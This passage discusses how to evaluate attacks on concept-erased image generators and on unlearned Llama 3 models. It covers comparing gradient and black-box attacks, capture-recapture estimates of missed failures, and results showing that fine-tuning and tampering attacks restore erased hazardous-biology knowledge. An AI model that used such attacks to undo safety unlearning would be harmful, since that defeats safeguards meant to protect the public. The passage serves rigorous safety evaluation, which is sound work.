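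AutoAttack's four attacks all change pixels, but attacks on generators vary in which inputs they change. A single combined score would mix failures that any user could cause with failures that require control of the sampler. An evaluation is more useful if it reports separate scores for prompts alone, prompts with pictures, attacks that need the sampler, and attacks that need the weights.

Generators also have no agreed equivalent of ε. Without any limit, the attacker could describe the erased object in detail or supply a picture of it. The tester might forbid prompts that name the object and input pictures that show it, but success rates from two studies with different rules would still not be comparable.

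### Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison can show what gradients contribute only if the attacks are otherwise alike, including searching the same variable within the same limits. The comparison of EvoSeed with SD-NAE doesn't meet this condition. The noise searches by Schweiger and colleagues come closest.

Both attacks should also start with the same information. If one gets example pictures of the concept, a copy of the text encoder or the original model, the other should too. The exception is the target model's weights, which only the white-box attack should get when the experiment measures how much access to them helps.

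Matching the amount of computation is harder because the attacks use it differently. A generator that takes 50 steps and makes two noise predictions per step runs the denoiser 100 times for each picture. One gradient step on the noise-prediction error needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the denoiser. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, generating one picture takes as much as about 33 gradient steps. Evaluators should therefore report each attack's success at several levels of total computation and judge the same number of final pictures from each.

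Even a gradient attack may use most of its passes through the model to try candidates. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that their version of GCG, the gradient attack on chatbots, used 10 to 50 backward passes and 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes.

The same judge should score the images from both attacks, with the attack labels hidden. If one attack used a judge's signal to guide its search, the other should too, and a different judge should give the final scores.

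### Estimating the failures that both attacks missed

Suppose a tester runs a white-box attack W and a black-box attack B on the same 100 cases. W succeeds on 40, B on 30, and both on 20. Together they expose 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 failures, including 20 that only W finds and 10 that only B finds. A tester who ran only W might conclude that 60 cases are safe, but at most 50 are.

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. They mark the animals from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The same reasoning applies here. B found 20 of W's 40 failures, or half. If B also found half of all the failures, its 30 finds imply a total of 60:

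N ≈ |W| · |B| / |W∩B| = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

By this estimate, both attacks missed 10 failures.

The estimate assumes that W's success on a failing case doesn't make B's success more likely. In practice, some cases are easy for almost any attack. Suppose that 90 of the 100 cases can fail, of which 20 are easy and 70 are hard:

| Cases that can fail | Number | W succeeds | B succeeds | Both succeed |
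|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Hard | 70 | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| All | 90 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Within each group, the attacks succeed independently. Among the hard cases, for example, the expected overlap is 70 × (20/70) × (14/70) = 4. The tester sees the same totals as before (40, 30 and 20) and again estimates 60 failures, but the attacks have missed 40 instead of 10. The shared easy cases increase the overlap, which makes B look more thorough than it is.

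In a real example, the two versions of P4D succeeded against ESD on 50.65% and 47.19% of prompts, and both succeeded on 31.26%. These figures give an estimate that 76.5% of prompts are vulnerable. But when Chin and colleagues tried three prompt lengths, one version alone succeeded on 77.91%. The estimate was therefore too low, as we would expect from two attacks that follow the same error.

The estimate can also be too high if the attacks tend to find different failures. With an overlap of 5, the formula would give 240 failures among 100 cases. If neither attack can find some failures, such as those that need an input picture when both attacks change only words, the overlap provides no information about them. When both attacks tend to find the same easy cases, the tester should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

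### Predicting one attack's success from another's

If success under one attack reliably predicted success under another, a tester could skip some attacks. Che and colleagues studied this with 65 versions of the language model Llama 3, trained by eight methods to forget hazardous biology. They measured how much each of 11 attacks raised the models' scores on a multiple-choice test. Five attacks changed the input, including two that used gradients and others that used prompts written by a language model or a person. The other six changed the model's weights or internal activations.

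The input attacks' success rates were correlated across the models, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.97. A model that resisted the gradient attacks usually resisted the gradient-free ones too. But neither the success rates nor their correlations rule out the possibility that one attack finds failures the others miss.

Tampering attacks were less closely related to the input attacks, and they often exposed far more. The original model scored 70%. These are some of the scores after training to forget:

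| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting would have looked almost perfect if tested only with input attacks. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also badly damaged the model's general abilities. Relearning can't easily explain all of the tampering results, because a single training step on 64 examples from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

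On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. Che and colleagues also tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. They suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown input attacks could achieve. It isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because the secret attack did better on the other five models. For Representation Rerouting, the estimate was 38 points above the best input attack.

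Combining input and tampering attacks modestly improved predictions. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result of any input attack, and the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with input attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering attacks included. The predictions carried over poorly to a different biology test, even with the same models and attacks. All 65 models came from one original model, so the correlations may not hold for other language models. Che and colleagues did not test image generators.
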